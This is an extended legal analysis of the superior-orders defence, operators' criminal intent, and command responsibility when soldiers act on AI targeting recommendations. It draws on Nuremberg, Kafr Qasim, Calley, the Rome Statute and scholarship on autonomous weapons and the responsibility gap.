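In his 1906 textbook on international law, Lassa Oppenheim held commanders alone responsible for the crimes they ordered. The Allies took almost the opposite position after the Second World War, as Garraway (1999) explains in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, which governed the trial of the major Nazi leaders, obeying orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, but the judges could reduce the sentence for it. An American draft would also have let the judges treat orders as a defence, but the final text left this out. The Soviet delegate, General Nikitchenko, had questioned whether it made sense to describe major criminals as carrying out a superior's order.

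The Nuremberg judges asked whether the accused had a "moral choice". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included this test in Principle IV of its 1950 *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles*. Under that principle, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was in fact possible. A soldier may have no such choice if an officer threatens to shoot them on the spot, but lawyers now usually treat that as duress, a separate defence.

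Neither text clearly helps a subordinate who was free to refuse but did not know that the order was illegal. In the Hostage case, one of the later trials of lower-ranking defendants, American judges accepted that a subordinate lacks criminal intent if they did not know that the order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. Diplomats then twice failed to agree on a general rule. A draft article for Additional Protocol I would have held people responsible if they "knew or should have known" that they were committing a grave breach. It won a majority, but not the two-thirds it needed.

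States finally agreed on a rule in 1998, in Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute*. An order relieves a person of criminal responsibility only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the plea matters mainly for war crimes.

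The first condition excludes many people. Garraway points out that a moral duty to obey is not enough, and suggests that the fear of losing a job isn't either. In 2024 the court's judges interpreted the article in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu under jihadist rule. According to Vallini's *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (2026), the judges defined an order broadly, as any explicit or implied demand on a person or group, including one addressed to people by their function. But they accepted a civilian hierarchy only if it resembled a military one.

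The judges also read the plea as available only to people who commit a crime themselves, not to those who contribute to someone else's crime. Vallini finds this paradoxical, because the person who did less would be worse off. For example, a pilot who fired a missile could use the plea, but an analyst who passed on the coordinates from a machine could not.

### The rules in national courts

A soldier is more likely to face a national court than the International Criminal Court, and national rules differ in how much they require a subordinate to find out about an order.

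| Rule | When an order can excuse the person who obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Nuremberg Charter, Article 8 | Never, but it can reduce the sentence |
| Rome Statute, Article 33 | The person had a legal obligation to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful |
| US Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d) | The accused did not know the order was unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known |
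| Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act | The order was lawful, or the person did not know it was unlawful and could not reasonably be expected to know |
| Italian military law | The person objected, the superior confirmed the order, and it was not manifestly criminal |

The US rule is relatively generous to the accused. The highest US military court confirmed that the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt (C.A.A.F., 2010). Garraway thought it unclear how much the accused would have to prove under Article 33.

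The Australian rule, which Walker-Munro discusses in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (2023), gives a court more latitude to consider what the accused could have found out. But it applies to offences under military discipline law, while for war crimes Australia's Criminal Code sets conditions modelled on Article 33.

Under Italian law, a soldier who thinks an order breaks the rules must say so and give reasons, then carry it out if the superior confirms it (Sergio, 2026, *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*). If the order is manifestly criminal, the soldier must refuse and report it. Lawyers disagree about orders that are criminal but not manifestly so, although a soldier who knows that such an order is criminal is still liable for obeying it.

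### What "manifestly unlawful" has meant

In 1918 a German submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and then fired on the survivors in their lifeboats. A German court in Leipzig convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. It held that subordinates can normally assume that an order is legal, but not when everyone knows it is illegal.

The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, at the start of the Sinai war, the authorities brought forward a curfew in several Arab villages at short notice, and a battalion commander of the border police told his officers to shoot anyone found outside after it began. Villagers away at work did not know about the change. In Kafr Qasim the police shot dead nearly 50 people as they came home. Officers in some neighbouring villages had the same orders but let people return. A military court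 convicted eight men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it like a black flag, and that illegality only a lawyer would notice is not enough.

The leading case in the United States is *United States v. Calley*. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley claimed he had acted on a captain's orders. The trial judge told the jury to consider what a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known about the order, not how Calley had perceived it. On appeal in 1973, a dissenting judge preferred a more lenient test, which rejects the plea only if the order's illegality is obvious to the "commonest understanding". The majority thought the choice of test made no difference in this case. According to War on the Rocks, the court held that even the most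 ignorant person in the army would have known the order was illegal.

An order can be manifestly unlawful even if national law permits it. East German border guards had legal authority to shoot people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall, but after reunification German judges found that the guards' orders clearly violated the basic prohibition on killing.

A subordinate may not recognise that an order breaks a technical rule. In the High Command case, American judges did not hold it against German commanders that they had passed on orders to use prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on such work was unclear. Garraway gives the example of a private who fires army-issued ammunition without knowing that it is a prohibited type of expanding bullet. Vallini notes that the few orders that courts have found not to be manifestly criminal involved war crimes and people of low rank.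 Killing is a normal part of war, so a soldier may have to know quite detailed rules to recognise when it becomes a crime.

### Whether a machine can be a superior

Article 33 covers orders "of a Government or of a superior, whether military or civilian". For a machine to count as a superior, its output would have to be an order, it would need authority over the recipient, and the recipient would have to be legally obliged to obey it. Some lawyers would add that it must be possible to hold a superior responsible for the order.

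A machine's output can easily take the form of an order. A message instructing a drone crew to strike a set of coordinates is a written demand addressed to particular people, as the Al Hassan definition requires. A score or recommendation is not a demand, even if the people who receive it almost always accept it.

The main obstacle to treating a machine's instruction as a superior order is authority. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) considers the reverse question of whether a commander can be criminally responsible for a weapon as if it were a soldier. It argues that the relationship between superior and subordinate exists only between people. Authority passes down the chain of command from one responsible person to the next, and nobody can delegate it to a machine that cannot bear responsibility. By the same reasoning, a machine cannot hold authority over a soldier.

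Spadaro also reports the opposing view of Buchan and Tsagourias, who think control over an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's control over soldiers. One could similarly argue that an AI agent is a superior, since it might assign people tasks, check whether they complete them and move them between shifts. The International Criminal Court looks at comparable powers when deciding whether a commander controls a force. But a clerk who draws up the duty roster may do the same things without outranking anyone.

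The obligation to obey has to come from law. In the United States, *Article 92*, as given in an older edition of the Manual for Courts-Martial, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces", which software is not. The article also covers breaches of general regulations and neglect of duty, so a soldier could still be punished for ignoring a system if regulations, rather than the system itself, oblige them to follow it.

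The argument from responsibility is a weaker ground for denying the plea to someone who obeyed a machine. The Nuremberg judges held that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) notes that artificial entities lack moral agency. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) adds that the law on ordering a crime assumes a human who can have intent, knowledge and control. If a machine counted as a superior, a court might excuse the soldier and find nobody above to punish. This is a good reason not to extend the plea to machines, but it does not prove that the plea cannot apply, because a subordinate can plead the orders of a superior who has since died and cannot be punished.

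The best opposing argument is that a machine may relay a human command. Soldiers obey orders they hear over a radio because a commander issued them, even though the radio itself has no rank. In *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, Liivoja and Massingham studied the rule that military ships and aircraft must be under the command of an appropriate person. They conclude that the commander need not oversee every decision directly, and that what matters is whether the system fulfils the commander's intent. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", through which people authorise a system's conduct beforehand. A commander might therefore give an order in advance and let software fill in the details later.

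This is a convincing reason to find that an order exists, but it makes the commander, not the machine, the superior. It also has a limit, because targeting software, unlike a radio transmitting the commander's own words, supplies details the commander may never have seen. If a commander authorised strikes on rocket launchers and the software tells a crew to destroy a bridge, the crew can hardly claim that the commander ordered that strike.

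### Three ways the instruction can arrive

Whether the plea is open depends on how a person's authority reaches the soldier who acts.

| Situation | Is there an order, and whose? | Is the plea open? |
|---|---|---|
| A commander orders a strike because of a machine's output | Yes, the commander's | Yes, though mistake of fact often fits better |
| A standing order tells crews to strike whatever the system lists | Yes, that of the commander who issued it | Yes, if crews had to obey and the illegality was not manifest |
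| An AI agent sends a task that no human has seen, under a standing order | Yes, the commander's, within the limits of the standing order | As for the standing order |
| An AI agent sends such a task with no human authority behind it | No | No |

In the first situation, a commander accepts a machine's recommendation and orders a pilot to bomb a building. The order is the commander's, just as it would be if the tip had come from an informer. But the pilot may not need to plead superior orders. Vallini imagines a pilot who bombs what a superior has described as a weapons depot and cannot see that only civilians live there. That pilot has a separate defence, mistake of fact, which works the same way with or without an order.

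Garraway takes a somewhat different view and thinks Article 33 may be fair to a soldier who obeyed in good faith when others had information that made the order illegal. The choice between the two defences matters most to people outside a strict chain of command, who can claim a mistake of fact but not superior orders.

The plea is more useful to someone who knows the facts but misunderstands the law. Suppose the commander explains that the system flagged a man because he often changes phones, and wrongly assures the pilot that this makes the man a lawful target. Article 33 could excuse a junior pilot who had no reason to doubt the assurance, but it would be much less likely to excuse an officer with years of training in targeting law.

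In the second situation, a headquarters orders its duty crews to strike every target the system lists during the night. The commander who issued the standing order is the superior, and the Al Hassan definition covers orders addressed to people by their function. Crews that must strike each target therefore meet the first condition of Article 33. But if they may reject targets, each approval is their own decision, and they cannot easily claim that anyone ordered it. The same applies to the Australian officer with 90 seconds, because the partner's model only recommended the strike.

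The officers' account of Lavender is harder to classify because they also said they were expected to treat its output essentially as an order. If that expectation was a binding instruction, they could point to the commander who gave it. If it only permitted them to skip further checks, they had no legal obligation to approve anyone.

A standing order may also be manifestly unlawful itself, such as an order to strike every listed target even if the crew sees only children there. An order to skip further checks to save time may well breach the duty of precautions, but its illegality is less obvious to a junior operator. That operator could still lose the plea of superior orders over a particular strike, for example if the camera shows a red cross on the roof.

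The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier can spare someone they could lawfully kill. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons threaten this freedom because they use force to the full extent the law allows. A standing order to strike every target on a list would take the same freedom from a human crew, even if all the targets were lawful.

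In the third situation, an AI agent that manages a night's missions tells a drone crew to strike a vehicle at 03:15, and nobody at headquarters has read the message. If a commander has ordered the crew to treat the agent's tasks as binding, the order is the commander's as long as the task stays within the limits the commander set. Otherwise, the crew has no obligation to obey, and the plea fails at the first condition. Letting the agent direct crews without a commander's backing would also conflict with a principle that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites, that these systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

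A crew's sincere belief that a human sent the task is apparently not enough under Article 33, which requires that the person was under a legal obligation to obey. Vallini makes a related point with the Italian case of the *Asso 28*, a civilian ship that rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat. Its captain obeyed a man who called himself a Libyan customs officer and took the people back to Libyan patrol boats without contacting the competent authorities. Italian courts convicted him. A crew that received a convincing military message would have a better excuse than the captain, but would probably have to rely on the rules about mistake. The armed forces could prevent much of this confusion by showing on every task which person authorised it, or that nobody did.

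### When nobody can see that the order is illegal

The officers who fired on the lifeboats and the police in Kafr Qasim could see who they were shooting at. An operator may see only a set of coordinates, the label "command post" and a score. If the label is wrong, the error that makes the order illegal is hidden in data that the operator did not collect and may be unable to open. Such an order is unlikely to meet Halevy's "black flag" test for manifest illegality.

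Opacity can therefore favour people who ask few questions. Suppose a standing order requires an operator to strike a building on a target list. The screen links to the source notes, one of which records that the building has become a clinic. One operator strikes without opening the link. Another reads the note and strikes anyway. The second operator probably loses the plea because they knew the order was unlawful. The first may keep it, unless a court decides that a reasonable person in those circumstances would have opened the link.

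The first operator would have had a weaker defence under the "should have known" test in the 1977 draft. Australia's discipline law also lets a court consider whether it was reasonable not to spend five seconds on the link. The outcome is less certain under the US rule, because an ordinary person might see nothing wrong with the order as it appeared on the screen.

An operator who has seen families run out of three of the last ten targets the software labelled "command posts" has reason to doubt the eleventh, even if the software gives no explanation. A successful plea of superior orders excuses only the subordinate. The commander who gave the order may still be guilty, and the state is still responsible for a breach of IHL.

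Walker-Munro argues that the duty to disobey unlawful orders still applies when militaries use autonomous systems, but that to meet it soldiers must also learn how a system works, interprets information and reaches its recommendations. Before anyone issues an order, military personnel must be able to take reasonable steps to validate the system's output, for instance by comparing it with ground, air or satellite surveillance. Walker-Munro warns that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance. Commanders must make sure that someone has verified the system's contribution before they give the order.

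This answer fits the Australian discipline rule well, because what people can reasonably be expected to know depends partly on what they can find out. It fits Article 33 less well, because the article does not mention a duty to enquire. In practice, a junior member of a drone crew can enquire by opening a link or asking a question, but cannot send a satellite over the target. Walker-Munro accepts that rank, experience and urgency matter, and that soldiers may presume an order is lawful if nothing about it is clearly illegal. The proposal therefore puts more of a burden on the officer who gives the order than on the crew that receives it.

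### Orders that guide and orders that coerce

Vallini explains why the law ever excuses obedience by distinguishing two effects of an order. An order *guides* when it gives people a clear rule in a situation where ordinary morality seems not to apply. It can also relieve them, because responsibility seems to pass to whoever gave it. An order *coerces* when people obey because of a threat or a reflex from military training. Most orders do both to some extent. Vallini reads Article 33 as excusing people only if the order misled them about the law and they belonged to a strict hierarchy that trained them to obey.

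Machine output can strongly guide people's decisions. Participants in the simulated drone mission often gave way to a robot that had no authority over them and could not punish them. On Vallini's account, such guidance is not enough for a plea of superior orders, which also requires coercion. A standing order to follow the machine supplies that coercion, because a soldier who ignores the machine's list is then disobeying a commander.

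Time pressure makes it harder to tell whether an operator was ordered to approve a target or was free to reject it. Vallini stresses that strict hierarchies may deny subordinates the time, authority and procedures they need to examine an order. A headquarters that allows 20 seconds for each target has much the same effect, even if its written rules leave the decision to the operator. If it also reprimands people who reject targets, a court might reasonably find that approval was compulsory in practice. The written rules would then give the headquarters little protection, and the operator would have a stronger claim to the plea of superior orders.

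Vallini thinks the plea of superior orders is meant for people at the bottom of the hierarchy, including those who are poorly trained or whose superiors have sent them into situations too complex for them. An untrained private who has to supervise targeting software fits this description, but the officer who chose the software and wrote the standing order does not. Vallini also suggests that commanders may have a duty to train and organise their subordinates so that they can recognise and question criminal orders.

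### The duty to disobey and the risk of refusing

A soldier who recognises a manifestly unlawful order must refuse it. Italian law states this duty expressly, and German law requires soldiers to disobey any order that violates criminal law. Orders that are only suspicious are harder to deal with, because a soldier who refuses one and turns out to be wrong has disobeyed a lawful order.

Italian law punishes disobeying a military order with up to a year in military prison, or up to five years in circumstances of grave danger. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, as HonestMOS's *UCMJ Article 92* quotes it, soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference doesn't apply to a patently illegal order.

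Michael New, a US Army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because he believed that the mission and the uniform were illegal. In *United States v. New*, the military judge ruled that both were lawful and did not let the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, hear evidence to the contrary. The court-martial convicted New despite his sincere belief that the order was unlawful, and he received a bad-conduct discharge.

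The law can therefore make obedience the safer choice for an operator who has doubts. Suppose a standing order covers 100 targets and the operator has vague doubts about 20 of them. Five of the 20 are civilian homes, but nothing on the screen makes this obvious. If the operator refuses to strike all 20, he or she disobeys a lawful order in 15 cases. If the operator strikes them all, the strikes destroy five families' homes, but the plea of superior orders may well protect the operator from conviction.

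Asking for confirmation reduces this risk. Walker-Munro says that soldiers must seek clarification of ambiguous orders, and the Italian procedure gives them a way to object before they obey. Software can repeat an instruction but has no authority to confirm it, so a standing order to follow a system should name a person who is on duty and can answer objections. If that person confirms a strike, the soldier and any later investigator will know whose order it was. But asking takes time, and Italian law punishes soldiers who delay in obeying a lawful order as well as those who refuse. The standing order should therefore also state that requesting confirmation does not count as disobedience.

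## Criminal guilt when an operator relied on a wrong output

War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, and an operator who honestly believed a wrong output did not mean to attack civilians. This protects many operators even if they could easily have found the mistake. Operators who were free to reject a target cannot plead superior orders if the strike kills civilians, but they will seldom need that defence.

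### Why a failed check is not a war crime

As Spadaro explains, a breach of the duty to take precautions, which includes verifying the target, can make the state responsible but is not in itself a crime under international law. A prosecutor has to prove some other offence, usually one of two in the Rome Statute: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, or launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

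An operator's failure to check an output can still be evidence of intent and knowledge, because judges may infer both from the circumstances. An operator who had live video of children in a courtyard, for example, will struggle to persuade them that the building looked like a barracks. But judges must infer what the operator actually knew, and it isn't enough that a careful person would have known it.

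### What the operator must have known

Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will so occur. The court's judges have interpreted "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty, so it is not enough to foresee a possible result and accept the risk.

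In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) considers a hypothetical drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle and asks its operator for permission to fire. An operator who approves the strike intends an attack, but is guilty of directing it against civilians only if they also know that the car is civilian and intend civilians to be the target. An operator who trusts the drone's identification has neither that knowledge nor that intent. The offence of causing excessive harm is unlikely to apply either, because the accused must personally have judged that the harm would be excessive, and someone who trusted a screen showing no civilians probably never made that judgement.

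Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the mental element of the crime. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable one was honest. Coco imagines that the Patriot crew of 2003 had shot down a civilian aircraft instead of a British Tornado. If the crew believed the system's label, they would not have had the required intent, even if better training would have led them to question it. A mistake about which civilian is under attack is no defence. An operator who kills a shopkeeper, believing the software has found a journalist, still meant to attack a civilian.

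The hardest cases involve people who avoid learning the facts. Tim McFarland has proposed that "knowledge" should include wilful blindness, in which a person realises a fact is highly probable but avoids confirming it so that they can deny knowing it. Coco notes that the court had not adopted this reading by 2023, and that the accused could still lack intent to attack civilians. The court's judges have sometimes inferred this intent from the fact that an attack was indiscriminate, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area.

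### "Wilfully" and recklessness

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) used a broader standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) the judges read this word to include recklessness but not mere negligence. Case Matrix Network quotes a later ruling that confirms this reading. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the Protocol's offence is narrower in one respect, because it requires death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes the attack itself.

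The charges against Galić concerned a campaign against civilians that lasted almost two years, not honest mistakes, so it is uncertain how the judges would have treated someone who trusted a faulty target list. Much would depend on whether that person had noticed the risk. Coco argues that an operator who trusts a machine so much that they never consider it might be wrong is not reckless, unless the law also counts risks taken without noticing. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Marta Bo similarly concludes that operators would often not meet even a lower mental standard, because working with a machine changes what people perceive.

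The law can treat an operator who fully trusts a system more leniently than one who has doubts but approves its output anyway. Training narrows this difference. An operator who has just taken a course on the system's typical errors will struggle to claim that they could not have imagined one, and prosecutors could use the attendance record as evidence.

### Four operators and one wrong strike

Suppose a decision-support system recommends striking a building that it labels a command post. Three families live there, and the strike kills nine people. Each of four operators has ten minutes to decide, may reject the target, and can open the source notes and live video.

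The first operator reads in the notes that the army has left, sees the families on the video and approves the target. The second notices that the record is six years old and thinks families may well live there by now, but leaves the video closed to avoid having to reject the target. The third glances at the video, assumes the system is right and misses the washing and toys in the yard. The fourth reads the notes, watches the video and questions the analysts, but the families stay indoors and every record still lists the army as being there.

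The table compares their likely guilt under the two international standards and the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, which also has offences for carelessness.

| Operator | International Criminal Court | Yugoslavia tribunal's reading | US military code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew | Guilty of attacking civilians | Guilty of attacking civilians | Murder |
| Suspected and did not look | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty, through recklessness | Involuntary manslaughter or wilful dereliction of duty |
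| Checked carelessly | Not guilty | Not guilty | Dereliction through neglect, perhaps negligent homicide |
| Did all that was feasible | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The second operator's guilt is harder to decide. The International Criminal Court would probably convict only if the judges accepted wilful blindness. The Yugoslavia tribunal's standard fits better because this operator saw the risk and accepted it. But where a victim's status was in doubt, that tribunal also required proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. On that point, the defence would cite the "command post" label, and the prosecution would cite the operator's failure to open the video.

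The third operator has committed no war crime under either standard. A US court-martial could still convict the operator of dereliction of duty, which covers neglect of duties that a person knew of or should have known of. Negligent homicide requires only a lack of due care, while involuntary manslaughter requires a more serious disregard of foreseeable consequences. Both homicide offences also require an unlawful killing, and the defence would argue that a strike on an apparent command post was a lawful act of war.

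These operators all approved the attack. Guilt is less clear for someone who supervises an autonomous weapon and lets it continue. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who sees the bus and doesn't press "stop" has the knowledge that the first operator had, but has not acted. According to Opinio Juris, it seems that only offences defined by a result can be committed by omission. A failure to press "stop" therefore fits the Protocol's offence, which requires death or injury, better than the Rome Statute's, which punishes the act of directing an attack. Guilt also depends on whether the legal system treats an omission as equivalent to an act.

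### Commanders and their human subordinates

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly.

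It is much easier to prove that a military commander "should have known" of crimes than to prove the knowledge that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires of an operator. Civilian superiors have more protection than commanders, because they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

The low standard helps a prosecutor only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A commander who should have noticed that the first operator was approving attacks on families could be guilty, but the commander of the third or fourth operator could not be guilty on this basis, because neither operator has committed a war crime. Spadaro explains that if a weapon's autonomy prevents its operator from forming the required state of mind, the operator's superior also escapes this form of liability. A headquarters whose staff all honestly trust a bad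 system may therefore kill many civilians without its commander being liable under Article 28.

Spadaro argues that a system's first mistake puts both the operator and the superior on notice, and that the superior may have to withdraw the system until someone has corrected it. Suppose software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier on Monday, and the commander reads the report on Tuesday but leaves the software in use. An operator who has also read the report and approves a similar target on Wednesday without looking is closer to the second case than the third. But if the commander keeps the report secret, the operator may still be innocent, and a prosecutor would have to accuse the commander directly.

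### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) proposes treating the weapon itself as the subordinate, because a commander can instruct it, restrict where it operates, monitor it and withdraw it, much as with soldiers.

Command responsibility also requires the weapon to have committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether software can have knowledge, since it can sense a circumstance and predict a result, but they prefer to argue that the prohibited act is enough. A soldier with a serious mental illness who kills civilians may not be guilty, but a commander who could have prevented the killings still may be. Buchan and Tsagourias see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, so the weapon's lack of guilt does not matter.

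Under this theory, a commander would have to make sure the weapon had been tested, understand its limits, and correct or withdraw it after a failure. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Its operators could not communicate with it once it was inside the plant's isolated network, so the extent of a commander's control over such a weapon would have to be proved in each case. A commander would have no command responsibility for a weapon that pursued its own goal outside the framework of command.

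Spadaro rejects the comparison with the mentally ill soldier because an excuse is exceptional for a person, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. The doctrine also requires commanders to punish subordinates or send them for trial, and a commander can do neither to a weapon. Coco calls the proposal a minority view that had no support in practice or case law. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Although that rule concerns crimes rather than forms of liability, it should make judges cautious about reading "forces" to include software.

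In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) go further and would treat decision-support systems such as Lavender as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders. This is harder to defend than the proposal for cyber weapons, because a decision-support system only recommends an attack and a person still commits the prohibited act.

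### Commanders who set the limits

Commanders can also be guilty under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, which covers people who order a crime or commit it "through another person", even if that other person is innocent. A commander who knows that a list consists of ambulance drivers, but gives it to an operator as a list of fighters, commits a war crime when the operator acts on it by honest mistake. The provision on aiding a crime applies only to help given for the purpose of facilitating it, so providing a bad system is not enough to make someone an accomplice.

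Criminal guilt is less clear when a commander knows the error rate but not which targets are wrong. Suppose tests show that 10 per cent of the people a system lists are civilians, and the commander orders staff to review 1,000 names at 20 seconds each. If that review catches almost nothing, about 100 civilians will remain on the list. Each name is 90 per cent likely to be correct, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero.

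A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain that civilians would come under attack. The defence would answer that every army knows some of its attacks will hit the wrong people, and that knowing the error rate is different from intending to target civilians. This answer is convincing if the commander did what was feasible to reduce the errors. It is much weaker if the commander knew that a ten-minute check would spare 90 of the 100 civilians, had the staff to do it and refused because it would reduce the number of strikes. The commander would have accepted avoidable deaths, which looks like recklessness under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. At the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would still have to show that the attacks were so indiscriminate that civilians were in effect their target.

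The officers' account of Lavender, which Israel's military denies, describes a similar decision to allow very short checks despite a known error rate. To assess anyone's guilt, a court would need to know who saw the results of the army's accuracy test, what they took "error" to mean, and what other checks they considered.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the "responsibility gap" as arising when an algorithm, or a person relying on one, carries out a prohibited act and no human has the state of mind required for the crime. The third and fourth operators are in this gap, although only the third did anything wrong.

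The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that the same gap exists when a soldier kills a civilian by mistake with no machine involved. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, reports his view that the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. The objection is sound for a single strike, but software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets. It also divides the relevant knowledge among developers, analysts and commanders, so nobody may know enough about what went wrong to be guilty.

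State responsibility fills part of the gap because it doesn't depend on anyone's criminal intent. The Rome Statute leaves it unaffected, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) finds that the UN's work on autonomous weapons reaffirms a state's responsibility for deploying AI in armed conflict. The state would be responsible for the third operator's carelessness, and might be responsible for the strike that the fourth operator approved if an intelligence agency could feasibly have corrected the records. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that relying only on criminal trials is a poor strategy because they mostly look backward, and that the rules on state responsibility should complement them. But victims need a government that admits the breach or a court that can hear their claim, and compensation would not establish who decided that 20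 seconds was long enough.

**Military discipline** does not require proof of a war crime. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin at the time. In 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military took administrative action against 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that the attack was unintentional. An AI recommendation was not at issue in that case. Coco discusses such recommendations using an imagined drone strike and a hypothetical version of the Patriot accident. In the Minab case, no disciplinary action was publicly known by late November 2026.

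**Prosecution for negligence** would reach the third operator. National codes can already allow this, as the US example shows. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence or even strict liability for crimes committed with automated or autonomous weapons, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. Strict liability would require no guilty state of mind, so it could punish the fourth operator for a mistake that no feasible check would have revealed. Spadaro makes a similar objection to holding commanders automatically liable for a machine.

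A new offence of recklessness would be fairer. Jens David Ohlin has proposed one, "recklessly perpetrating an international crime", which would cover the second operator and perhaps a commander who ignored a known error rate. Scharf and Bazzy would instead adapt existing law to make people liable if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Their wording needs a limit, because almost any reliance on an imperfect system makes some unlawful outcome more likely. Justice in Conflict describes further proposals, including Paola Gaeta's idea of treating an autonomous weapon as an unwitting intermediary through which a person commits a crime. That person would still have to control the circumstances and foresee the likely result.

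### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

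An officer who approves targets is an obvious person to blame when the output is wrong, because the log lists the officer's name beside the strike. The choice of software, the age of the data and the number of reviewers are in other files, if anyone recorded them. Filler argues that any accountability gap results from institutional choices rather than from the technology, and warns of "moral car washing", in which leaders claim that they lacked knowledge or control while people below them are held responsible.

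A strict duty to check could make this worse. Suppose a regulation requires operators to verify every target independently, but their headquarters allows only 20 seconds for each, which is too short to do so. Every approval then breaches the regulation, and after a wrong strike investigators can accuse the operator without asking who set the time limit. An operator who did everything feasible would look the same as one who checked carelessly. US military law offers some protection, since failing at a duty through ineptitude is not dereliction, but a competent operator who was rushed might not benefit.

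Abolishing the duty would let a headquarters approve targets without anyone having to look at them. It would be better to limit the duty to what is feasible in the time allowed, and to make superiors justify that time limit. Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain in full why they accepted a machine's recommendation. This could expose weak reasoning before a strike if operators had ten minutes for each target, but if they had 20 seconds, they would probably paste in a standard sentence, which prosecutors could later use against them.

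The record of each strike should therefore include how long the operator had to decide, which sources were available and whether the operator had asked for more time. It should also name the officer who set the time limit, so that investigators know whom to question next.

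## The duty to oversee AI systems in civilian law

Criminal courts judge individuals, but the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act mainly binds organisations. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system will have to appoint competent overseers and give them the authority to overrule the system. These duties do not apply yet, and they barely define what the overseers themselves must do. Lawyers have the clearest personal duty to check a machine's output, and courts have been punishing them since 2023 for filing citations that AI invented.

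### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, public services, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

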